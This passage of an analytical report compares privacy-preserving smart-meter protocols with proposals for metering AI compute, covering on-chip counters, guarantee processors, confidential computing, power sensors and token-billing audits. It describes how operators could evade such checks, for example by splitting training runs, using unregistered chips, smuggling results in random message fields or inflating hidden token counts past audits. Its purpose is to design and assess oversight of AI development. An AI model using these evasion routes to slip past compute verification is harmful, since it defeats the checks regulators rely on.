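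However, these figures overstate how much old equipment hindered masking. Elster added masking to an existing meter without new hardware, and Dutch grid operators disabled the remote off-switch with a software update. Operators could evidently change installed meters when they considered a risk serious enough.

### Who would have paid and who could choose

Anderson and Fuloria attribute many of smart metering's security problems to conflicts of interest. In most countries, energy retailers would control the meters. In their account, retailers most wanted to use the meters to move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment without sending a team to the house, and hiding readings doesn't help with that. Detailed readings could also help a retailer keep its customers in a market where Anderson and Fuloria say profits depend heavily on confusing tariffs.

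Households would have gained the privacy, but they couldn't choose the protocol. At most, they could refuse the meter or withhold consent. Jawurek and colleagues add that consent means little where a monopoly supplies the electricity, because customers can't switch to another supplier.

Supporters of the protocols did give companies reasons to adopt them. Microsoft (2016) claimed that signed readings would reduce certification costs. Because the cryptography would expose any tampering with a calculation, only the measuring part of the meter would need the strictest certification. The signatures would also serve as evidence in disputes. No published cost comparison tests the claim about certification.

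Defend told companies about the risks of doing nothing. The Dutch Senate's refusal had forced grid operators to halt their rollout and cost them millions in investments, and the European data protection rules then under negotiation included fines of up to 2% of worldwide revenue. Alliander was convinced enough to pay for the tests. But Alliander runs a grid and doesn't sell electricity, so it had less use for data on customers' habits than a retailer did. The incentive argument therefore applies better to retailers than to grid operators, though Ofgem found one supplier that wanted pseudonyms for all consumption data.

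### What the law accepted

European data protection law requires that data be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose. Read strictly, this could mean that a utility which needs only a total may collect only a total. In practice, according to Jawurek and colleagues, the principle favours the most private option only when the options are otherwise equal, which they hardly ever are. A company can argue that a private system costs more to build and maintain because such systems are uncommon, so the lack of existing deployments becomes an argument against new ones. By 2012, neither businesses nor regulators had read the principle as requiring technology that collects less data.

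Jawurek and colleagues give two reasons why regulators preferred rules. Politicians, lobbyists and consumer groups can all understand a rule about who may see which readings, and a regulator can change it without changing any equipment. But a rule that is easy to change is also easy to break, and misuse can be penalized only after it happens, whereas masking the readings prevents it.

Similarly, in later decisions, Ofgem accepted an opt-out without assessing any cryptographic protocol, and the Dutch accepted consent and a list of approved purposes.

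The law allowed meters without these protocols, so nobody had to deploy them. That doesn't explain why companies didn't deploy them voluntarily.

### Remaining trust and customers' concerns

A sceptical utility could have argued that the protocols didn't reduce the need for trust enough to justify deploying them. *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* assumes a tamper-resistant meter that all parties trust, and does not protect against malicious hardware or firmware. Aggregation also depends on a truthful list of group members. If customers have to trust the manufacturer and the operator anyway, a legal promise not to look at the readings might seem nearly as good.

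But the alternatives that regulators chose require more trust than masks do. A central body that receives all the readings can misuse them without changing any firmware, and an employee can leak them by accident. The trust that masks still require may have made the protocols less appealing, but neither Ofgem's decision nor the account of the Dutch test gives it as a reason for rejecting them.

Customers' views could matter more, since a company has little reason to fix a problem that few people mind. In the survey Ofgem cited, only 16% were unwilling to share half-hourly data for settlement. Customers may also have objections that a protocol wouldn't resolve. *Privacy and data sharing in smart local energy systems* (Vigurs, Maidment and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies of concern about sharing energy data. The main worries were that detailed data would reveal home life and intrude on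 people's autonomy, choice and control. Masks address the first worry, but they don't help a customer who objects to a compulsory meter or to a company that switches appliances on and off.

These studies don't show whether customers would have wanted a private protocol. Many asked about hypothetical situations, and according to Vigurs and colleagues, nobody had formally tested measures to overcome such concerns. Researchers had focused on technical solutions instead. Of the roughly 5,900 records the reviewers screened, they excluded 3,845 for offering nothing else.

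Asghar and colleagues report that privacy concerns delayed smart meter rollouts in a number of countries. Where concern was strong enough to stop a rollout, governments responded by requiring consent and granting a right to refuse, which give people control more directly than masking meter readings does.

### Secure aggregation in phones and browsers

A method similar to the masking protocols did reach ordinary users. In 2017 researchers at Google published a way to add up contributions from phones for federated learning, in which each phone improves a shared model using its own data and sends back only the changes. The server needs just the sum of these changes, so pairs of phones hide their contributions with masks that cancel when added, as the meters of Kursawe and colleagues do.

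Phones often lose their connection, so the method has to work even when messages are missing. Each phone adds a private mask that keeps a late message hidden, much like the extra secret number in the scheme by Acs and Castelluccia. Unlike in that scheme, the phones give each other, in advance, shares of the secrets behind both the pair numbers and the private masks. If one phone drops out, the others release shares that let the server rebuild that phone's pair numbers and the private masks of the phones that did report. For any one phone, they release shares of its pair secrets or of its private mask, but never both. The recovery also works if more phones drop out partway through, as long as enough remain to supply the shares. Google later reported using the method, with added noise, to train a text-selection feature on Android phones.

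Prio, which researchers at Stanford published in the same year, splits each contribution between two or more servers. No server can read a contribution as long as at least one server follows the protocol, and the servers can reject invalid values. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to collect statistics from apps that warned people of exposure to the virus, and separate organisations ran the servers.

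A common standard is taking longer. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, is developing the *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, which collects totals without revealing any contributor's data. Its working group published a first draft in May 2022. The group's final review began in September 2025 (Pitman, Patton and colleagues, 2026), but in December the document went back for revision, partly because it depends on a second draft, about the underlying cryptography, that wasn't ready either. Before publishing draft 18 in May 2026, the editors told the IETF mailing list that they hoped to restart or continue the review. Draft 19, dated 6 July 2026, was still marked as work in progress (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026).

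Companies are investing in this work. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026), written by employees of Apple and the network company Cloudflare, is a draft extension for setting up measurements. However, a draft is not evidence of use, and this one doesn't show how many phones or browsers run the protocol.

Apple and Google didn't wait for the standard. Each controls the operating system on its own phones and could add the protocol in an ordinary update. An electricity meter has to work with equipment and software from several companies, so a utility has much more need of a finished standard. Other conditions differed too:

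| | Phones and browsers | Household meters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing device | The total from the remaining devices is usually good enough | Somebody still has to pay for the missing home's electricity |
| Faulty value | The server can discard it | Somebody has to replace it with an estimate |
| Individual data | The company can do without it | The company uses it for checks, disputes and some bills |
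| Gain for the company | Statistics that users might otherwise refuse to provide | Often less data than the law already lets it collect |

Better cryptography can solve only part of the problem with missing devices. A company training a model on phones can manage if a third of them drop out of a round, because the model improves a little less and the company tries again with other phones. But suppliers would dispute the charges if a third of the meters were missing from a settlement total, even if the protocol had correctly added up the rest.

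### Which explanations fit the cases

Deployment on phones makes two of the explanations less convincing. Phone users also have to trust the vendor's software and depend on the server not to fill a group with invented participants, but this didn't prevent deployment. Deployment also didn't require widespread demand from users, so modest concern among electricity customers can't be a sufficient explanation either.

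Germany's experience suggests that cost and old equipment weren't the deciding obstacles. German law required a new certified device, and manufacturers built it despite an expensive evaluation. This is a single case, and the device also serves security purposes, but it shows that the industry would pay for technical protection when legally required to.

Privacy measures should have been cheap to add in Britain while Ofgem was redesigning settlement from the ground up, but the industry still replaced centrally held totals with centrally held individual readings. Old equipment only partly explains this, because the meters and their network were already in place but the central systems were new.

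The best-supported explanation is that utilities had uses for individual readings and the law let them collect those readings under rules that required no new technology. Both reasons appear in the decision-makers' own documents.

Need and self-interest are much harder to separate. A supplier that wants to find settlement errors and one that wants to study its customers will ask for the same data, and both can say they are looking for errors. High cost is also hard to separate from lack of gain, because a company calls a change too expensive when it costs more than the company expects to get back. Nobody has published the full cost of deploying masks or private bills.

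Dutch grid operators forecast the load on local cables, but they aren't allowed to routinely collect quarter-hourly readings from some households. They fill the gap with standard profiles, which they already have. Masked readings would give a more accurate total, and the operators can update the meters remotely. That they still use the profiles suggests that they didn't think the extra accuracy was worth even a fairly small change to the meters, although they may also have doubted that the law would let them collect masked readings without consent.

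## What proposals for compute metering ask a meter to show

The cryptographers who designed private electricity bills expected to meter computers in the same way. In 2011 Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial used a bill for 10,000 processors as the worked example for their rebate scheme. That year two of them applied for a US patent on the low-bandwidth version of private billing. *Privacy-Preserving Metering with Low Overhead* (Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2012) lists cloud computing among the resources that its meter could cover. One figure shows a meter for a computing resource, which could be a web service or a set of CPUs or GPUs, and billing works as it does for electricity. GPUs are the chips that now do most AI work. The European Patent Office's page for a related application, *Privacy-Preserving Metering* (2013), also lists cloud computing and gives a priority date of October 2010.

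The patent application doesn't specify what a GPU meter would count, and it allows the meter to be placed anywhere as long as its readings are accurate and certifiable. Researchers writing since 2024 have had to be more specific about what the meter counts and where it goes.

### Who would read the meter

Compute metering has three likely users, and each needs a different figure:

| Who reads the meter | What they want to know | What the meter would have to show |
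|---|---|---|
| A cloud customer | Whether the bill is right | Chip-hours rented, or units of text processed |
| A regulator | Whether a model's training crossed a legal threshold | Operations performed for that model, on all chips together |
| A treaty partner | Whether the other country could have carried out a forbidden training run | That declared work accounts for nearly all available chip-hours |

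A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and is the industry's standard billing unit. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the literature counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers that can have a fractional part.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which chips would sign measurements of the work they did during a training run, so that a regulator could check the total a developer reported. A US executive order temporarily required such reports for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

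Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. It does 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 20,000 chips. The regulator therefore needs the sum of the readings from thousands of meters.

A treaty partner has to rule out work that nobody reported. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline how a data centre could help with this:

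1. It keeps a register of what its chips did.
2. Inspectors check the register, for example by re-running some of the listed work in a data centre that both sides trust.
3. The data centre argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 14 million, the remaining 400,000 are far too few for the run in the example. But if twelve data centres each left 400,000 chip-hours unverified every month, the total would be 57.6 million in a year, so the treaty partner has to add up unverified chip-hours across sites and over time.

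Even a perfect meter can't count work done on undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres as a separate problem, which inspectors might tackle by tracking chips from the factory onwards. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users would not be metered.

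### Tokens on an AI bill

Customers who use a language model over the internet usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider typically charges for all of it but shows the customer only a summary. In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), one request used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

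*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls for ways to audit bills for hidden reasoning tokens without access to the full reasoning. It raises the same concern about AI agents, whose bills can include hidden calls as well as hidden tokens.

Researchers have proposed several ways to audit the number of hidden tokens a provider bills for. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider builds a hash tree from numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The tree makes any later change to the list of fingerprints detectable. A trusted outside auditor uses it to check the count, and also tests whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. In experiments, this method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Predictive Auditing* uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, then compares the estimate with the bill.

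In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined these two audits and a third, and found that a dishonest provider could pass all three with inflated counts. All three are weak because they rely on evidence the provider supplies or influences. A hash tree commits the provider to what it submitted, but it can't show that the model produced it. Private electricity billing avoids this problem by starting from a sealed meter. Hoque and colleagues likewise conclude that honest token billing needs evidence outside the provider's control, such as signed statements from trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs of the computation or re-execution by a third party.

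Even a correct token count is a poor measure of computation, because a large model performs many more operations per token than a small one. Token counts can be used for billing, but a regulator or treaty partner needs a different unit.

### Declared and performed operations

Two honest people can count different numbers of operations in the same training run, depending on whether they include repeated calculations. Training repeats two main steps. In the forward pass, the model processes some data and produces many intermediate results. In the backward pass, the chips use these results to work out how to adjust the model. Storing and fetching every result takes memory and time, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed.

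Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, which count each distinct calculation once, from hardware operations, which also count repeats. A developer can calculate the number of model operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, while a counter on the chip records hardware operations.

The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Consider a run that needs 3 × 10^25 operations for the forward passes and 6 × 10^25 for the backward passes:

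| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Model operations, which the developer declares | 9 × 10^25 |
| Forward calculations that the chips repeat once | 3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware operations, which the chips perform | 12 × 10^25 |

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this run is below the limit by the first count and above it by the second, so a rule has to state which count applies. If the rule uses model operations, a hardware counter isn't enough, because someone also has to establish how many of the counted operations were repeats.

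The rule also has to state whether operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers count equally, because many AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

Chip-hours are easier to count, but an inspector then has to decide how many of them the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

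Utilisation here is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into model operations. The chip in the earlier example has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared 9 × 10^25 operations would take 50 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 62.5 million at 40%. If the inspector assumes 50% but an honest developer achieved only 40%, 12.5 million chip-hours look suspicious.

Assuming high utilisation leaves less room for undeclared work but causes more false alarms. Training runs commonly achieve around 50%, according to Baker and colleagues, but the figure ranges from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work, hardware and software. They suggest assuming a level achievable in practice and helping operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

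An agreement could also cap the number of hardware operations per model operation. Banning repeats would make the two counts equal but substantially reduce efficiency. A cap would be easier to apply when a finished model answers questions, because repeats aren't normally a problem then.

### Four places to measure

| Measuring point | What it counts | Whom the outside party has to trust | Distance from hardware described in 2025 |
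|---|---|---|---|
| Counter on the chip | Operations, instructions and data moved | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Chips have counters, but users can reset them |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Whatever its software can derive from the chip's traffic and state | The makers of the processor and its enclosure, and whoever controls the software | Needs new hardware |
| Confidential computing | Nothing directly; it certifies which program ran on which data | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some chips have it, without enough protection against their owner |
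| Power sensor outside the chip | Energy, from which an inspector estimates chip-hours or operations | The sensor's makers and whoever guards it | Ordinary meters suit a whole site; measuring single chips may require altered servers |

### Counters on the chip

AI chips already count floating-point operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, because programmers use these figures to find out why a program is slow. Users can reset the counters, which makes them useless as evidence against the user. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that record similar quantities and that the owner can't reset.

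Such a chip would sign its counts much as a smart meter signs its readings. The outside party would receive the chip's public key before measurements began, and the private key must never leave the chip.

The meter also has to keep its total through a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails.

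A counter shows in detail what the chip did, but the outside party depends on the company that built the chip. This is awkward for a treaty between rivals, since each side may distrust the other's chips. Baker and colleagues add that companies design AI chips for speed and early release, which can conflict with security, and that they usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture.

### Receipts from a guarantee processor

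A separate processor could do the measuring, so that its designers can concentrate on security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, calls this design FlexHEG.

A FlexHEG device puts one or more AI chips and a guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor sits between the chips and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass in and out, as well as part of the chips' internal state. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and could also disable the chips permanently.

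The processor can sign receipts for the work it recorded and combine them with receipts from other devices. Suppose three devices recorded 20, 35 and 30 units of work on one model, and the limit is 100. Together they could issue a signed statement that the model took fewer than 100 units. The regulator would not learn the total of 85 or the three separate figures.

The processor's software can also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months. The power to change the rules could rest with the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between. This choice matters because whoever holds that power can restrict how the chip is used as well as measure its use.

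Petrie and colleagues want an open design that anyone can audit and a supply chain that all parties can monitor, so that rivals can trust the same device. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also discuss simpler network taps, which would record a random sample of the data passing between chips so that it could be compared with the declared work.

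### Certificates from confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip and produces a signed statement of which program ran. Cloud companies use it to process customers' data without being able to read it. For metering, Baker and colleagues propose certificates stating that a particular program and dataset produced a particular model. A program that both sides had approved could then calculate the number of model operations without revealing the developer's code or data.

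An operator might leave out some certificates, just as a household might leave out its evening readings. Baker and colleagues would address this with secure boot, a check at start-up that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would certify every piece of work.

In a cloud service, the hardware protects the customer's data from other people, but metering hardware has to produce accurate records while in the possession of an owner who may want false ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing protected environments lack the physical security for this. The digital security of these environments is also uncertain. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies.

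### Power meters outside the chip

An electricity meter can measure computation without requiring anyone to trust the chip. The simplest use is to count chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest meters on the units that supply power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to detect interference.

Estimating operations from energy is harder. A chip that draws 500 watts for an hour uses 1.8 million joules. If it performs 10^12 operations per joule, it has done 1.8 × 10^18 operations, but at half that efficiency it has done half as many with the same meter reading. Efficiency depends on the type of calculation, how much data the chip moves, its temperature and its cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, changes in the weather over the day made throughput vary by 1–2%.

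Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026) found that power measurements alone set only a weak limit on how much undeclared computation could have occurred. Baker and colleagues had already proposed combining power measurements with other checks, such as re-running part of the declared work.

Detailed power measurements can also leak information about that work, much as a load curve reveals what the people in a household are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

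### Chips, pilots and laws

By 2025, several chip companies, including Nvidia, Huawei and Google, had built or announced forms of confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the GPU versions couldn't yet protect work spread over several chips, as large training runs must be, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Newer chips may have closed this gap. Trustworthy counters remained further off. In 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading them still didn't exist.

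Secure metering would be expensive if it required new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. That is six times Anderson and Fuloria's estimate for replacing 100 million European electricity meters.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing to run safety tests on AI models while protecting confidential information. The pilot is evidence that such hardware can work when both parties have secrets to protect, but it didn't measure how much computation anyone had done.

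Governments set legal compute thresholds before there were meters to check them. The US order relied on developers to report their own totals. The EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, also relies on developers' own figures.

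## Which parts of the meter protocols carry over to compute

Proposals for compute metering describe the hardware in more detail than the arithmetic. Most of the calculations below therefore extend the household meter designs to AI chips and don't come from a published compute protocol.

### A month of chip-hours

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and every hour each chip's meter signs a commitment to how long the chip ran. If all the chips run for 30 days, the site uses 7.2 million chip-hours and produces 7.2 million signed commitments. The operator sends these to a regulator with the total running time and one combined opening, and the regulator checks them as a utility checks a time-of-use bill. At the speed that Danezis and colleagues measured in 2010, the check would take one server core about four minutes.

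To turn chip-hours into operations, the regulator uses a public weight in place of the price. The weight is the number of operations it assumes a chip performs in an hour:

| Assumed utilisation | Weight, in units of 10^16 operations | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 144 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 38% | 137 | 0.99 × 10^25 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations lies between the last two rows. Changing the assumed utilisation by two percentage points is enough to move the site across the threshold, and real utilisation varies much more than that. The proof is equally valid in all three rows, because it shows only that the operator multiplied and added correctly. The weights also depend on the chip's peak speed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate this speed themselves, by comparing the chip with known ones or scanning its layout, because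 the manufacturer could be colluding with the operator.

An operator that wants to hide even the total can add a range proof. In the table's units, the limit is 1,000 million. With a weight of 137, the total is 986.4 million, so the operator proves that the remaining margin, 13.6 million, is not negative. With a weight of 144, the margin would be −36.8 million, and the operator couldn't make the proof. Checking one such proof took about a tenth of a second in 2010. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG devices to support the same claim, but the regulator would then have to trust the guarantee processors for both the measurement and the addition, whereas with commitments it has to trust the meters only for the measurement.

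The example also shows that chip-hours may contain little to hide. 10,000 chips can produce at most 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a regulator who sees that total knows that every chip ran in every hour. Real totals may also be close to the maximum, because AI chips are expensive and operators try to keep them busy. The sensitive readings are the ones that vary from hour to hour, such as counts of operations or data moved, which could reveal when a training run started or failed. Commitments hide these readings well, but measuring them requires a trustworthy counter on or beside the chip instead of a simple running-time meter.

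### One model, several jobs and several providers

Legal thresholds apply to individual models, but a data centre may work on many models at once. The household protocol could handle this because the meter also commits to a second value, normally the time, which determines the price. For compute, that value could be the name of the model the chip was working on. The regulator would sign a table that gives hours spent on the model being checked a weight of 144 and all other hours zero. The operator would then prove the weighted total without showing which hours counted.

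This rules out the fast version of the protocol, since the regulator mustn't know which weight applies. At the speed of the 2010 threshold proofs, checking 7.2 million hourly readings would take one server core about a week. That would be a serious burden for a household's computer but not for a company with 10,000 AI chips.

A clock can certify the time, but the label is harder to certify because a simple counter can't identify which model a chip is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested this software against operators who disguise their work. If operators choose the labels themselves, they can make one training run appear as several. Ansari cites a calculation that the training run for the language model BLOOM, which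 used 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations.

A customer can also divide a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees a total above the threshold. Providers could detect this by sharing their customers' figures, which they may be unwilling or unable to do. The 2016 revision of the billing protocol, which combines several meters into one proof, suggests another way. Suppose a customer rents 3 million chip-hours from one provider, 2 million from another and 1 million from a third. Each provider signs a commitment to its figure, and the customer proves to the regulator that the sum is below 7 million. The regulator doesn't learn how the customer divided its business, and the providers learn nothing about each other.

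A customer could leave out an account, just as a household could leave out a meter, so the regulator would need a list of all the customer's accounts, including those of subsidiaries. Customer identity checks could supply part of this list, but Ansari notes that these need coordination across providers, and they don't cover chips a company owns itself.

### Missing hours and missing chips

Hourly readings make gaps easy to notice. Each chip must report 720 readings in a 30-day month, including a zero for each idle hour. A chip without power can't sign a reading, but the regulator can compare the meter's running total before and after the interruption.

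Missing readings are easier to handle for compute than for electricity. Electricity settlement needs a good estimate for each missing household, but a regulator checking an upper limit on compute can count a missing hour as full use. If 1% of the readings in the example are missing, this adds at most 72,000 chip-hours. The rule also gives the operator a reason to keep the meters working. It would need some tolerance, because faulty equipment could push an honest operator close to the limit over it on paper. It also wouldn't suit a cloud bill, because the customer would pay for hours it never used.

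An unregistered chip produces no gap. A utility usually knows which homes are connected to its cables and installs their meters, but nobody has an equivalent list of AI chips. Ansari considers a registry that follows each chip from the factory feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023. The registry would have to include small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large training run together, and that anyone breaking an agreement would have reason to spread the work out.

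### Totals for five operators

The aggregation protocols solve a different problem, in which several parties want to reveal their combined use but not their separate figures. A government might want to know how much computation all its large AI companies perform, for example. Suppose five operators use these amounts in a month, in millions of chip-hours:

| A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
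| 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 100 |

Masks are practical here. Five operators need only ten shared keys, and the aggregator can telephone to ask for a missing message. Even the searching protocol of Kursawe and colleagues, which lets the aggregator check each message, becomes feasible, because it requires only 20 deliveries of published values per interval.

The group is too small to protect its members. If the aggregator publishes the total of 100, B can subtract its own 25 and learn that its competitors used 75. If B, C, D and E pool their figures, they learn that A used exactly 40. A larger group isn't available at the frontier of AI because, according to O'Gara and colleagues, only a handful of developers work there, typically with more than 100,000 advanced chips. California's rule for releasing electricity totals would forbid publishing this total, since the group has fewer than 15 members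 and two of them each account for more than 15% of the total.

The aggregator could keep the total secret, so that no operator could subtract its own figure from it without the aggregator's help. Or the parties could reveal only whether the total exceeds an agreed limit, using the secret-sharing design in which independent authorities compare hidden numbers. An answer of "below 120" reveals much less to A's rivals than the total of 100. But the limit has to stay fixed, because anyone who can ask about any limit can find a whole-number total between 0 and 127 with seven questions.

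Masks add little inside a single company. They could hide each chip's readings in the site's total, but the company already knows those readings and can add them up itself. It needs to convince an outsider that it added them correctly, which the billing protocol lets it do.

### Noise among operators

Differential privacy would protect the five operators from subtraction, but the noise would make the total almost useless. If one operator may account for 40% of the total, the noise for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of √2 × 40%, or about 57% of the total. In roughly one month out of four, a true total of 100 would be published as less than 43 or more than 157. Reducing the standard deviation to 5% requires an ε of about 11, which raises the factor e^ε to around 80,000 and leaves almost no privacy guarantee.

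Noise is more practical for hiding a short period at one site. The data centre with 10,000 chips can use 240,000 chip-hours in a full day. Hiding any single day in the monthly total, at ε = 1, requires noise of about 340,000 chip-hours, or 4.7% of the total. Hiding any single week requires noise equal to 33% of the total.

A regulator or treaty partner would also object to noise that lowers the total, because it can conceal a violation. As with the surcharges on private bills, a rule could let an operator report more chip-hours than it used but never fewer. This would protect the regulator or treaty partner, but the added chip-hours could push an operator's reported total over a threshold when its actual use was just below it.

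Operators could also hide variations in compute use by running meaningless work on idle chips, much as a battery can disguise a household's load. The meter's readings would be constant and still correct. This uses extra electricity, and under a treaty it could look suspicious, because the operator would have to account for the meaningless work too.

### Commitments to traffic

The published design closest to the household one commits to a data centre's traffic instead of its consumption. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a separate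 facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

Random checks can work even when there is a lot of traffic. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Opening a random sample of hourly meter readings would work the same way, provided the inspector has something independent to compare them with.

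The design also deals with the danger of hidden information in approved messages, which is familiar from manipulated household meters. In a data centre, the operator might smuggle out the results of forbidden work in parts of a message that are normally random. The device therefore rewrites those parts with random numbers that both sides generate together. To protect the operator, a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives it a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that only hashes are sent.

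As a result, the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues consider this valuable because, according to a survey they cite, no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable opponent hasn't sabotaged a chip during design or manufacture. A software update can't repair such sabotage.

The hashes can't replace a meter, though, because they can't be added up to give a number of operations, and the device detects undisclosed work only when its results leave through a monitored link. A forbidden model that stayed inside would go unnoticed unless someone also monitored the links between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues don't address undeclared data centres. They have designed the device but haven't built it, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

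### Where compute is easier to meter

There are far fewer AI chips than electricity meters, and each chip is far more expensive. A security component that costs $20 would add 10% to the price of a $200 meter, but less than 0.1% to that of a $30,000 chip. The component needn't take up much of the chip either. Ansari describes a proposal for 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which together would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. But Ansari thinks the blocks may be too small once designers add the necessary defences against attack.

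Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and TSMC dominates their manufacture, so a new feature could reach much of the market without the agreement among many manufacturers that electricity meters require.

Unlike most households, operators can also pay for secrecy and have some say in the equipment they use. AI companies want to protect their models and trade secrets, and Petrie and colleagues report that demand for this protection has already driven chip makers to build confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers might also gain customers, because governments might have less need to restrict exports if they could reliably see how chips were being used. They add that governments might demand extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

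### Where it is harder

Household protocols assume a tamper-evident meter, and Ansari argues for the same standard in AI chips. On this view, hardware that can't withstand every attack is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for commercial companies and ensures that an attack by a state leaves evidence inspectors can find. Ansari thinks even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers sabotage during design or production the more serious threat.

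However, compute metering can tolerate much less cheating than electricity metering can. A utility stays in business even if some customers tamper with their meters. The 20,000 chips that carried out a run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example are 0.5% of the 4 million that Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023. Even if the other 99.5% had untampered meters, one organisation that controlled the remaining 0.5% could still carry out the run. The motive to cheat is also stronger, since a state or company might gain a military or commercial advantage, while a household saves money on its bill.

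The person reading an electricity meter can usually trust its manufacturer, or at least the authority that certified it, but a treaty partner reading a compute meter may trust neither. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs provide little trusted data about their use and that well-resourced owners can modify them. The paper tests whether timing and memory measurements can indicate activity even when the chip and the computer that controls it are untrusted. The results are statistical signs that a chip is working, which could alert an inspector, but a billing protocol needs an exact, signed reading.

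A cluster's workload is also less regular than a household's consumption. A home's use last Tuesday is a fair guide to its use this Tuesday, but a cluster can go from full load to none when a training run ends, so its past use is little help in estimating a missing reading or checking a doubtful one. This matters most when an inspector wants an estimate of actual use and not just an upper limit.

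### Would the same obstacles return?

**Computation** is less of an obstacle for metering AI compute than it was for smart meters, where it was already a minor one. The calculations for a whole site take minutes or days on one old server core.

The need for individual readings is one of the best-supported explanations for meters, but for compute it depends on who is checking. It is weaker for a regulator that wants to compare a total with a threshold, and stronger for a treaty partner, because chip-hours don't show whether the work was allowed. Somebody has to examine what the chips did, for instance by rerunning part of the work. A total can't replace that examination, though cryptography or a shared facility can keep it confidential.

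**Installed equipment** is about as much of an obstacle for compute as it was for smart meters. Elster added masks to existing meters with new software, but a secure counter on a chip needs new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. However, meters outside the chip could be ready sooner, and chip makers depend less than meter makers on common standards, which are slow to set.

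The **incentives** to adopt private metering are different for AI compute. Utilities could already collect detailed readings, so a private protocol would have given them less information. AI regulators start with very little, so even a bare total would be a gain for them. The reluctance is likely to come from the operators. They would prefer private metering to open inspection, but most current rules require neither, and reporting their own totals exposes them less than any meter would.

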